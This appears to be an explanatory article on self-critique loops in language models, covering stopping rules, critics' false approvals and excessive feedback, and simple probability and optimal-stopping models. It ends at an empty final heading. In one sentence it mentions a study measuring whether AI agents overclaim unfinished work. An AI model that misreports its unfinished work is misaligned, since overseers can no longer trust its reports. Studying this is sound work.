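# When language-model critics stop revising: early approval, excessive feedback and critic size

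## The critique loop and the ways it can end

Iterative self-critique is a technique for improving a large language model's answers. A generator writes a draft, a critic comments on it, and a reviser rewrites it using the comments. All three can be the same model with different prompts. In self-critique proper, the same model writes and critiques the draft. One critique followed by one revision makes a round, and rounds repeat until a stopping rule ends the loop.

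A critique loop that ends too soon leaves faults in the draft, while one that runs too long wastes time and money and may lead the reviser to spoil something that was already right. People often attribute these failures to the critic's size, claiming that small critics approve too early and large ones give excessive or off-target feedback. This is a hypothesis, and it needs careful testing because different failures in the loop can look alike to an observer.

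### A schedule goes through the loop

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) included a small worked example in their models' prompts. The task is to plan a day in San Francisco, starting in the Mission District at 9:00 AM, to meet as many of four people as possible. James is in Alamo Square until noon, Joseph is in the Sunset District until 3:00 PM, Emily is in the Financial District until 3:30 PM, and Kevin is in the Castro from 7:30 to 8:30 PM.

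In the draft plan, the traveler meets James at 9:11 AM, goes straight to the Castro and waits there almost nine hours for Kevin. The traveler then reaches Emily at 8:08 PM and Joseph at 9:09 PM, long after both have left. The critique identifies these two missed meetings and lists the hours when Emily and Joseph are available. The revision keeps James at 9:11 AM, moves Joseph to 10:42 AM and Emily to 12:27 PM, and ends with Kevin at 7:30 PM, so all four meetings fit.

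Yang and colleagues end the process after one revision, whatever the critic wrote. In a loop that can run longer, the critic must also give a verdict, either accepting the draft or sending it back. In this example, a good critic would send back the first plan, then accept the revised one because every meeting falls within the allowed hours.

### The critic's two jobs

The loop in this form goes back to *Self-Refine* by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023). They had one model, such as GPT-4, act as generator, critic and reviser in turn, with no extra training. They wanted comments that were actionable (proposing a concrete change likely to improve the output) and specific (pointing to the phrases that should change). One task was to rewrite a review to reverse its sentiment. When they replaced the comments on this task with only "something is wrong", the rewritten reviews won 73% of comparisons,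 down from 85%.

A critic can reach the right verdict without giving usable comments. If it wrote only "this plan is wrong" about the schedule, it would be correct, but the reviser would have to find the error alone. Critics also make useful comments and then accept the plan anyway. For example, a critic might point out that Emily leaves at 3:30 PM but still approve the schedule, which would end the loop before the reviser could use the comment.

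A critic's wrong verdicts measurably reduce the gains from revision. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 solved 64.1% at the first attempt and still 64.1% after criticising and revising its own work. When Madaan and colleagues used the known answers to send only wrong solutions for revision, the score rose to 68.9%. The gains for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had less room to improve, were smaller.

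In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the accuracy of a critic's verdicts "discriminability" and the usefulness of its comments "helpfulness". They found that training can improve helpfulness while discriminability stays poor. They trained a critic with 3 billion parameters on maths problems and based its reward only on the outcome of revision. Some reward schemes made the critic too conservative, so the reviser spoiled fewer correct answers but fixed few wrong ones. Another scheme gave a reward of 1.0 when a wrong answer became correct and only 0.2 when a correct answer stayed correct. That critic became aggressive, and the reviser fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more correct ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

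Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, therefore score the two jobs separately. Their critic reads the source code of a web page and marks each requirement as met or unmet, and browser tests show which marks are right. The score for verdicts is

$$D = a_{\text{fail}} + a_{\text{pass}} - 1$$

where $a_{\text{fail}}$ is the critic's accuracy on unmet requirements and $a_{\text{pass}}$ its accuracy on met ones. A critic that passes everything gets $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, and so does one that fails everything, so neither habit earns credit. The score for comments is the average quality of the pages that the reviser produces from them, minus the quality of the draft. It depends on the reviser as well as the critic, which is one reason why a correct diagnosis does not always lead to a good repair.

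### Five kinds of stopping rule

The loop in *Self-Refine* ends either at a preset round or when the feedback contains a stopping indicator, such as a score, that the prompt tells the critic to produce. Madaan and colleagues chose the condition for each task, with a general limit of four rounds. In sentiment reversal, for instance, the loop ran until the review reached the target sentiment or the fourth round ended. Later systems have mostly used variations of these two conditions.

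A loop that ends on the critic's verdict is easy to program. The developer prompts the critic to reply with a fixed word if nothing needs to change, and the software stops the loop when it finds that word. The word is CONFIRMED in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and APPROVED in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026). *Double-Checker* (2025) also ends the loop when the model judges its own solution correct.

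With a score threshold, the critic rates each draft and the loop ends once the rating reaches a set value. Some systems use the model's stated confidence as the rating. Ratings don't always rise with each revision, so deciding when to stop doesn't settle which draft to keep. In one *Self-Refine* run, a model invented acronyms and scored them out of 25. The scores were 11, 17, 12 and 17, so the program returned the best-scoring version rather than the last.

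A loop that runs for a fixed number of rounds needs no judgment about when to stop, but the number may be too high or too low. *GIER* (2025), which uses this method, notes that extra rounds can bring redundant changes or slight regressions, while too few leave gaps. Systems with a more sophisticated stopping rule usually still cap the number of rounds, since nothing else guarantees that the loop will end.

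The loop can also end when the drafts stop changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) argues that requiring two identical drafts in a row is too strict, because a model may keep adjusting punctuation and hyphens in an otherwise settled text. The paper suggests waiting until the change stays below a small threshold for several rounds. Shrivastava applies the same idea to meaning. His software turns each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and stops when the distance between successive drafts falls below 0.06 twice in a row. On one question the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop ended at the fourth draft. Stability is weak evidence of quality, though, because two very similar answers can share the same omission, as *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out.

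The last kind of rule uses an external check, rather than the language model's judgment, to decide when to stop. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) distinguishes loops that end on a judgment of quality from loops that continue until a test suite, a format validator or a running program reports success. For the schedule, a few lines of code could compare each meeting with the person's hours. The known answers in the maths experiment were also an external check, but real questions, unlike those in benchmarks, rarely come with known answers.

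Designers often combine stopping rules. Shrivastava's software checks first for the word APPROVED, then for two small changes in a row, then for a round in which a separate quality score did not rise. It stops at six rounds even if none of these occurs.

### How verdicts and comments go wrong

A verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The percentages in the table come from Yu and colleagues, who had a DeepSeek model judge its own first answers to 500 multi-step reasoning questions.

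| | Draft meets the criteria | Draft is wrong or falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic accepts** | Right acceptance (68%) | False acceptance (16%) |
| **Critic sends back** | False rejection (6%) | Right rejection (10%) |

Yu and colleagues stress that 78% of the critic's verdicts were right, but a critic that accepted everything would have scored 74%, because 74% of the first answers were correct. The critic accepted about three in five of the wrong answers. Its verdicts score roughly 0.30 by the formula of Meng and colleagues, where a perfect critic would score 1. Accuracy after the whole loop was still 74.0%, so revision brought no net improvement.

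Early approval is a false acceptance that ends the loop when another round could have improved the draft, whether or not the improvement would have justified that round. If the reviser could not have fixed the fault, accepting the draft was still wrong, but it was not early approval, because stopping did not reduce the draft's quality. The 16% in the table is therefore an upper limit on early approval in that experiment, and the true figure may be much lower.

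Feedback can be true and still be excessive, meaning that it goes beyond what the task requires. The repaired schedule, for example, leaves more than six idle hours in the Castro before Kevin arrives. A critic could fairly point this out, but the goal is only to schedule the greatest number of meetings, so sending the plan back for that reason would be a false rejection. In one of the *Self-Refine* transcripts, GPT-4 rated a rewritten review "Very negative", which was the target, but still suggested making it more negative. Prompts can also cause excessive feedback. *Toward Epistemic Stability* has the critic name exactly three flaws in every draft, to prevent an empty critique. A draft with one flaw therefore gets at least two unnecessary comments, and a draft with none cannot be approved without criticism.

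Off-target feedback names a fault that the draft does not have, or misses the one that matters. Yang and colleagues include an example, apparently by accident, in their prompts for a task on speeding up programs. The original program counts duplicates slowly, by rescanning the whole list for every item. The draft already fixes this by building a table of frequencies in a single pass. The sample comment still criticises the repeated scanning and recommends a table of frequencies, and the sample revision rewrites the draft by hand into a longer program that does the same thing. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) classifies such errors more finely, separating criticism of flawless text from a wrong description of a real flaw, a wrong estimate of its severity, and a suggested fix that would introduce new errors.

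### What the number of rounds leaves open

The length of the loop is not enough to identify any of these errors. A loop may end at once because the first draft was good or because the critic wrongly accepted a bad one. It may run long because the task was hard and needed several repairs, because the critic made too many comments or off-target ones, or because the reviser failed to carry out good ones. A loop can also continue after the critic is satisfied if the critic's reply does not begin with the required word.

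Telling a justified approval from a premature one requires an independent measure of the drafts. In the *Self-Refine* maths experiment, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Checked against the answer key, only 74.8% of its first answers were right, so at least 19% of all its answers must have been both wrong and approved.

Two experiments from 2026 produced a very short loop and a very long one, and both did worse than a simple alternative. In *ATLAS*, Qin, Cao and Xie (2026) ran a *Self-Refine* loop with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the critic accepted the first draft on most questions. A version that had a more sceptical prompt and could not stop early scored higher on three of four benchmarks, which suggests that some of those acceptances were premature, though the change of prompt may account for part of the gain. In Shrivastava's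 experiment, the critic's approval never ended the loop before the six-round cap on any of the 60 test questions. Yet the first drafts scored slightly higher than the sixth, 0.700 against 0.670, a difference small enough to be chance.

### What critic size means

Shrivastava's critic was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it is presumably far larger. The Llama critic never approved, and Claude approved almost at once, which is the opposite of the common claim about critic size. This comparison is very weak evidence about size, because the two critics answered different questions under different prompts, and different companies trained them on different data by different methods.

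Critic size here means only the number of parameters. Training, general ability and the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers are separate, but all tend to change along with size when the models come from different makers. In *Self-Refine*, for example, Vicuna-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, often could not produce feedback in the required format and sometimes invented a conversation instead of revising its draft. Madaan and colleagues suspected its training, which had consisted of chat transcripts, but someone comparing it with GPT-4 could easily have attributed the whole failure to size.

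A comparison is cleaner within one family of models, whose members share an architecture and a training method. Yang and colleagues used six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, as the critic and kept the generator, reviser and prompts the same. They then repeated the experiment with four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. This design can show how critic size affects the final draft, but not whether a larger critic would have stopped sooner or later, because there was only one round and the critic gave no verdict.

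## When another round is worth its cost

Whether another round is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to repair a wrong draft or spoil a correct one, and on how well the critic identifies drafts that need work. A simple probability model combines these factors and shows how a critic that rarely approves a draft can give better results than a lenient one in a long loop but worse results in a short one.

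### The balance of repair and damage

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, sort drafts into two states, correct and wrong. In one round, a correct draft stays correct with probability $p_{cc}$, and a wrong draft becomes correct with probability $p_{cw}$. If $a(t)$ is the share of drafts that are correct after $t$ rounds, the correct drafts one round later are those that stayed correct plus those that the reviser repaired:

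$$a(t+1) = p_{cc}\,a(t) + p_{cw}\,(1 - a(t))$$

Suppose that rounds are forced, meaning that every draft goes through every round whatever the critic's verdict. The share of correct drafts then settles at a value $a^*$ where repairs exactly replace damage. Putting $a^*$ on both sides of the equation and solving for it gives

$$a^* = \frac{p_{cw}}{1 - p_{cc} + p_{cw}}$$

Each round multiplies the distance between the current share and this limit by $p_{cc} - p_{cw}$, so most of the movement comes early.

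Xie and colleagues simulated weak critique with $p_{cc} = 0.7$ and $p_{cw} = 0.15$, which gives an accuracy limit of $0.15/0.45$, or 0.33. For strong critique they chose 0.9 and 0.3, which gives $0.3/0.4$, or 0.75. They assumed that only 10% of first drafts were correct, so even weak critique raises the share to 20.5% after one round and 26% after two. Forced rounds lower accuracy whenever it starts above the limit, so if half of the first drafts are correct, weak critique lowers the share to 42.5%, then 38%, then 36%.

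In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same equation and tested it with eight language models on eight datasets. They measured the two probabilities in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured values. They also set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to six values between 0% and 100%, and it converged to the same level each time. Their loop was simpler than most, because it asked the question again with only the latest answer in view, without separate comments or a record of earlier attempts.

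Real revisers can be much better than the simulated weak one at leaving correct answers unchanged. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), language models revised multiple-choice answers with guidance from the answer key. They kept 97% to 99.9% of their correct answers but fixed only 17% to 37% of the wrong ones. Guessing at random among the remaining options would have fixed 33%.

### Why good drafts are hard to improve

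A round raises accuracy only if it repairs more drafts than it spoils. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes this as a break-even condition, which in the notation above is

$$p_{cw} > \frac{a}{1-a}\,(1 - p_{cc})$$

For revision to raise accuracy when 75% of drafts are correct, the repair rate must be more than three times the damage rate. At 95%, it must be more than nineteen times as high, so a reviser that spoils over 5.3% of correct drafts lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this matters especially for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. Comparing critics is also harder, because a critic may seem to get worse only because a developer has paired it with a better generator, which leaves fewer wrong drafts to repair.

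The rates at which a language model repairs wrong answers and spoils correct ones also depend on which model it is paired with. Reitich had two models solve the same 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing each other's worked solutions. With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With Llama's, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 correct ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The models exchanged worked solutions rather than critiques, but the change in accuracy is calculated the same way, from the answers repaired and the answers spoiled.

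### Two critics with opposite habits

So far the critic's verdict has not determined which drafts are revised. Revising only the drafts that the critic rejects protects the correct ones it accepts, but also leaves the wrong ones it accepts uncorrected. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives an exact formula for a single round of this procedure. The gain is the share of drafts that are wrong, times the chance that the critic rejects them, times the chance that revision repairs them. The loss is the share that are correct, times the chance that the critic rejects them, times the chance that revision spoils them.

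The following example is illustrative and uses invented verdict rates. Half of all first drafts are correct, and revision follows Xie and colleagues' weak values. Critic A accepts 95% of correct drafts and 60% of wrong ones. Critic B accepts 20% of correct drafts and 2% of wrong ones. A's rates exaggerate the common claim that small critics approve too easily, and B's rates exaggerate the claim that large critics keep sending work back.

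After one round, A's loop gains $0.5 \times 0.40 \times 0.15 = 0.03$ and loses $0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.0075$, so accuracy rises from 50% to about 52%. B's loop gains $0.5 \times 0.98 \times 0.15 = 0.0735$ but loses $0.5 \times 0.80 \times 0.3 = 0.12$, so accuracy falls to about 45%.

Now let each loop run until the critic accepts a draft. Write $x$ for the chance of ending with a correct draft when the current one is correct, and $y$ for the same chance when the current one is wrong. For critic A,

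$$x = 0.95 + 0.05\,(0.7x + 0.3y), \qquad y = 0.40\,(0.15x + 0.85y)$$

The equation for $x$ adds the chance that A accepts the correct draft at once to the chance that A sends it back and the loop still ends well. The equation for $y$ has no such first term, because accepting a wrong draft ends the loop badly. The solution is $x = 0.986$ and $y = 0.090$, and since half of the drafts start in each state, 54% of tasks end correct. For critic B,

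$$x = 0.20 + 0.80\,(0.7x + 0.3y), \qquad y = 0.98\,(0.15x + 0.85y)$$

which gives $x = 0.874$ and $y = 0.770$, so 82% end correct.

A similar pair of equations counts the revisions. If $m$ and $n$ are the average numbers still to come from a correct and a wrong draft, then for critic A

$$m = 0.05\,(1 + 0.7m + 0.3n), \qquad n = 0.40\,(1 + 0.15m + 0.85n)$$

The average of $m$ and $n$ is 0.3 revisions per task. With B's rates in place of A's it is 12.

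Most real loops limit the number of revisions. Suppose the program allows at most three and returns the last draft without another verdict. The table shows how 10,000 tasks move through B's loop.

| Draft | Correct | Wrong | Correct ones that B accepts | Wrong ones that B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Second | 3,535 | 5,365 | 707 | 107 |
| Third | 2,768 | 5,317 | 554 | 106 |
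| Fourth | 2,332 | 5,094 | no verdict | no verdict |

With critic B, 4,593 tasks end correct, or 46%, which is below the starting accuracy. That total combines the correct drafts B accepts with 2,332 correct drafts from tasks that reach the cap. Nearly three quarters of the tasks reach the cap, and less than a third of those end correct. Critic A still finishes at 54%, because it accepts 7,750 of the 10,000 first drafts immediately and few tasks reach the cap.

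A perfect critic, which accepts every correct draft and no wrong one, gives a useful comparison.

| | Correct, no cap | Average revisions | Correct, at most three revisions | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 54% | 0.3 | 54% | 0.3 |
| Critic B | 82% | 12 | 46% | 2.4 |
| Perfect critic | 100% | 3.3 | 69% | 1.3 |

B does well in the long loop because it is ten times as likely to accept a correct draft as a wrong one, while A is only about 1.6 times as likely. The verdict score of Meng and colleagues would rank A higher, at 0.35 against 0.18 for B. But the better choice also depends on the cap and the cost of a round, so a verdict score alone isn't enough to choose between them. With no cap, B's accuracy is 28 percentage points higher, but it needs almost 12 more revisions per task, so it is the better choice only if a round costs less than about 2.4% of what a correct answer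 is worth.

### When the same mistake comes back

Critic B's 82% depends on the assumption that each verdict is independent of the earlier ones, which may well be false. B wrongly rejects four in five correct drafts, but under that assumption it has a new 20% chance of accepting each correct draft the reviser produces. A real critic might reject a new draft for the same bad reason as the old one.

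When a language model judges the same text repeatedly, its verdicts are far from independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge 250 answers against reference answers, ten times each under three different prompts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two verdicts on one item, then $N$ verdicts carry as much information as

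$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the items with an even balance of right and wrong answers, $\rho$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Asking more often could never bring the figure above two. A more recent model was also very consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times over whether AI agents had been open about unfinished work, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of 774 cases.

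In a critique loop, the critic sees a new draft each time, but it can still repeat its errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined how an automatic verifier marked different answers to the same maths problem. The correlation between its errors was 0.53, so eight answers gave about as much information on those errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was strongest for answers with hard-to-parse notation, such as fractions and square roots, so the figure may not apply to a critic that reads for content. Adding other critics may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models gave only as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

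An extreme version of the earlier example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each critic's reaction is fixed for each task, with the same average rates as before. Critic B then accepts any correct draft on 20% of tasks and none on the rest, and independently accepts any wrong draft on 2% of tasks. In a very long loop, the tasks divide as follows:

- On 78.4% of tasks B accepts nothing, and the drafts drift towards the forced-round limit of 33% correct.
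- On 19.6% B accepts only correct drafts, so the loop eventually ends well.
- On 1.6% B accepts only wrong drafts, so the loop eventually ends badly.
- On 0.4% B accepts everything, so half of the tasks end correct.

The total is $0.261 + 0.196 + 0 + 0.002$, or 46%, instead of 82%. Neither twelve revisions nor a hundred would bring B's loop back to the 50% it started from.

But consistency does not hurt every critic. For critic A, the same calculation gives 67% instead of 54%. On tasks where A detects one wrong draft, it now detects every later one until the reviser succeeds, whereas before, each wrong draft had a new 60% chance of being approved. Most of the remaining error comes from wrong drafts that A never detects. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models this by dividing errors into those a verifier can detect and those in a fixed blind region. In the simplest case, each round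 removes a fraction of the detectable errors and none of the blind ones, so more rounds cannot reduce the error below the blind portion.

A model can also keep failing to correct the same errors. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model had corrected 20% of its errors after one round and the same share after three. Three independent attempts, each with a 20% success rate, would have corrected 49%. GPT-3.5 and Claude reached 68% and 61% by the third round. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Rereading can often fix calculation slips, but it tends to leave mistakes in setting up a problem uncorrected. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's.

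Xie and colleagues' measurements allow a rough test of the two-state model. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 30.5% of problems at the first attempt. One round of self-critique fixed incorrect programs for 2.5% of all problems and broke correct ones for 0.9%. These rates give $p_{cw} = 0.036$ and $p_{cc} = 0.971$, from which the equation predicts 37.6% after five rounds, but the measured figure was 29.6%.

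The same calculation is possible for twelve combinations of a generator, a benchmark and a critic that had no special training. The prediction was more than one percentage point too high in eight, close in three and too low in one. Repeated failures would explain why most predictions were too high, since easy repairs happen first and hard ones remain. Early approval may also have contributed, because Xie and colleagues designed their loop to end when the critic judged a solution correct.

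Reitich tested whether knowing only that a draft is correct or wrong is enough to predict the next round. Mistral answered a problem, answered again after seeing Llama's solution, and then passed its answer to Qwen 2.5, which checked it and could replace it. Reitich multiplied the success rates of the two steps and compared the product with the actual result across both. Within the same set of tasks, the two figures usually agreed within a few points, but in one group of tasks they differed by 13. When he used average rates to predict results on new tasks, the predictions were 12 points too high for pairs of linear equations and 11 points too high for the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of task cut those errors to 2 and 6 points. The two-state model therefore seems useful for a quick estimate of the next round, but one pair of averages is not enough to forecast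 a long loop over mixed tasks.

### A threshold for stopping

Many tasks have better and worse drafts rather than just correct and wrong ones. A program may work but run slowly, and each revision may make it a little faster. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) treats the decision of when to stop revising as an optimal stopping problem. Optimal stopping is the branch of mathematics that studies when to end a process if each further step uses resources but may bring an improvement.

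Each draft has a score $x$ between 0 and 1. Stopping earns $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the value of a perfect score, and every further round costs $c$. Let $V_k(x)$ be the best expected result, after paying for any further rounds, when $k$ rounds have passed and the current score is $x$. It obeys the Bellman equation

$$V_k(x) = \max\left\{\beta x,\; -c + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{k+1}(x')\right]\right\}$$

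where $x'$ is the uncertain score after the next round. The first term is the value of stopping now. The second is the value of paying for a round and making the best choice afterwards. At the maximum number of rounds the loop has to stop, so $V_N(x) = \beta x$, and one can work backwards from there to find the best choice at every earlier stage.

In general, the rule for deciding whether to run another round could be complicated and change from round to round. Hammar and colleagues prove that a single threshold is enough under two conditions. The first is monotonicity, meaning that a better draft now scores at least as well after the next round as a worse one would. The second is diminishing returns, meaning that another round adds less when the draft is already better.

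The proof has three steps. Diminishing returns make continuing less attractive as the score rises, so each stage has one cut-off, above which the loop should stop. With fewer rounds left, continuing offers fewer chances to improve, so the cut-off cannot rise from one stage to the next. Finally, the program always keeps its best draft, so the score never falls. A draft that has reached the cut-off will therefore still be above it after any further round, and the only question left is whether one more round would pay for itself. The answer is the same at every stage, so the cut-off is too. It lies at the score where

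$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[x' - x] = c$$

If a perfect score of 1 is worth one dollar and a round costs one cent, another round is worthwhile only if it is expected to add more than 0.01 to the score. This rule could end revision too early if returns don't diminish from round to round. For example, a reviser might need to spend one round reorganising a program, without raising the score, before it could make a large improvement in the next.

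The result resembles the Pandora's box problem, in which a player pays to open boxes with random prizes and keeps the best one. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply it to language models that write several independent answers. The best policy is again a fixed threshold, set where the expected improvement from one more answer just justifies the compute needed to generate it. Since the quality of the answers isn't known in advance, their method learns the threshold as it generates them. It matched the quality obtained from a fixed number of answers while generating 15% to 35% fewer. *BEACON* (2025) also updates its estimates after each answer, and tends to continue for longer when the quality of further answers is uncertain. Hammar and colleagues need conditions on how scores change because each draft in a critique loop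 builds on the last, whereas these two methods generate each answer separately.

They tested their threshold on EffiBench, a set of programming tasks that measures how efficiently code runs. They ran ten rounds on 50 tasks with each of three models: Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1. Most of the improvement in scores came in the first three or four rounds, but each round added about the same cost, between a quarter of a cent and one cent depending on the model. The average curves they fitted to these data satisfied both conditions.

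They then chose thresholds by simulation and tried them on 50 new tasks, with up to ten rounds. For all three models and all four values of $\beta$, the threshold balanced quality and cost better than stopping after any fixed number of rounds from one to six. It also beat an existing adaptive method. The best fixed number depended on $\beta$, and was higher when the user cared more about quality. The proof assumes that the fitted curves are exact. They are only approximate, but the results on new tasks suggest that they were accurate enough for this kind of work.

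### Keeping the best draft

Stopping was much easier in this experiment than in ordinary self-critique because the scores came from running the code and the system kept the best draft so far. Any draft that failed its tests scored zero. A bad revision could waste a cent, but it could not lower the final score.

The second feature is easy to copy if the loop has a reliable score. In an example from *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson, 2024), a language model asked for a six-word sentence writes two, five and then three words, and the software returns the five-word attempt. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) compared always replacing the old version with accepting a revision only if it scored higher. After one round, the selective rule did better with both Qwen3 models tested. With constant replacement, the larger model did best after the second round and slightly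 worse after the third.

A critic's verdict offers neither safeguard. An answer of "accept" or "send back" does not rank the drafts, so if the loop reaches its cap, the program has no basis for choosing among the rejected drafts. A critic can give numerical scores instead, as in the *Self-Refine* acronym task, but then the program keeps the draft that the critic rates highest, which may not be the best. For example, if a critic misread Emily's hours in the San Francisco schedule, it could give its highest score to a plan that misses her. Choosing the highest of several unreliable scores also favours drafts that the critic happens to overrate.

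Good comments can still help when selection is poor. In their simulation, Xie and colleagues generated a series of drafts and had one of two imperfect classifiers choose among them. The weaker classifier accepted 60% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones, while the stronger accepted 70% and 20%. Strong critique with the weaker classifier could still beat the stronger classifier with no critique, because critique made more of the drafts correct.

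Even a program with no scores can choose more carefully which draft to return when the critic accepts none. In the example with independent verdicts and a cap of three revisions, critic B's loop returned the last draft in those cases, and 46% of its final answers were correct. Returning the first draft instead would raise that to 53%.

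## Approval before the draft is good enough

A critic can approve a faulty draft for at least four reasons. The first San Francisco schedule, which reaches Emily and Joseph hours after they have left, could pass in any of these ways:

- The critic does not notice the fault, because it never compares the arrival times with the hours when each person is available.
- The critic makes the same mistake as the generator. If both misread Emily's limit of 3:30 PM as 8:30 PM, even a careful comparison will find nothing wrong with that meeting.
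- The critic notices the fault and excuses it. It comments that the plan misses two people, then accepts it because the other two meetings work.
- The critic checks the old plan for consistency and does not attempt the problem afresh. The travel times add up and no meetings overlap, so it accepts the plan without looking for a route that reaches more people.

The critic approves the draft in all four cases, so a false-acceptance rate cannot show which one occurred. Researchers can tell the cases apart by changing what the critic receives, for example by adding a list of criteria or hiding the draft, or by giving the same draft to a different model.

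### How often critics accept wrong work

Some of the highest recent false-acceptance rates come from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered such questions from five datasets, then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong, about the error rate of tossing a coin. Medical images seem unusually hard to check. Five models had false-acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher on them than on everyday images.

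The rate also depends on how obvious the fault is. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a language model judged wrong answers that it had not written. It accepted 31% of the hard ones, 11% of the easy ones and 2% of those unrelated to the question, along with at least 97% of correct answers. For the model's own wrong answers, the paper gives two statistics from signal detection theory. The sensitivity $d'$, which measures how well the model tells right from wrong, was 1.78. The bias $c$ was −1.14, and a negative value means a leaning towards acceptance. By the standard formula these imply a false-acceptance rate of

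$$\Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) = \Phi(0.25) \approx 0.60$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gap between 60% and 31% may exaggerate the difference between judging one's own work and judging someone else's. A model's own errors fall on questions that it finds difficult, whereas it may know the right answer to many of the others.

Stronger models also approve faulty work when the task is hard enough. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected solutions to olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematical experts marked all 1,860 steps, and 29 models then marked the same steps. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 21% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56% and GPT-4.1 about 86%. The steps came from all three generators, so the Gemini and Claude figures mix self-critique with critique of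 other models' work.

Older studies of planning show how much the rate at which a critic approves bad drafts depends on which drafts the researchers count. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, 2023) tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving stacked blocks into a target arrangement. GPT-4 wrote and critiqued plans until it approved one or reached 15 rounds. Of the 45 final plans that were invalid, it had approved 38, or 84%. But this figure leaves out the invalid plans it had correctly rejected in earlier rounds. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, 2024) tested GPT-4's verdicts on 500 Blocksworld plans and found that it accepted only 64 of the 345 invalid ones, or 19%.

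These two figures are compatible, although the plans may have differed in difficulty. Suppose that the critic accepts each wrong plan with probability 18.55%, independently of its earlier verdicts, and that the reviser never finds a valid plan. The chance that the critic approves a wrong plan within 15 rounds is then $1 - 0.8145^{15}$, or 95%. A false-acceptance rate that seems tolerable for a single verdict can therefore cause most long loops to end in false approval.

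| Critic | Work judged | Wrong items accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small vision-language models | Own answers about medical images | 71% | Jin and colleagues |
| One language model | Own answers | About 60% | *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* |
| The same model | Answers it had not written | 2% to 31% | *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proof steps by three models | About 21% | Pandit and colleagues |
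| Claude Sonnet 4 | The same steps | About 56% | Pandit and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | Own final Blocksworld plans | 84% | Valmeekam and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 500 Blocksworld plans | 19% | Stechly and colleagues |

A critic can have a low rate of false approvals because it rejects almost everything. On Mystery Blocksworld, a version of the Blocksworld puzzle with misleading names for the moves, GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 397 invalid plans but also rejected 100 of 103 valid ones. It rejected 96% of correct solutions to a graph-colouring problem. Self-critique lowered GPT-4's accuracy on both tasks and on an arithmetic puzzle, and raised it only on ordinary Blocksworld, from 40% to 55%.

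### Stopping with criteria unmet

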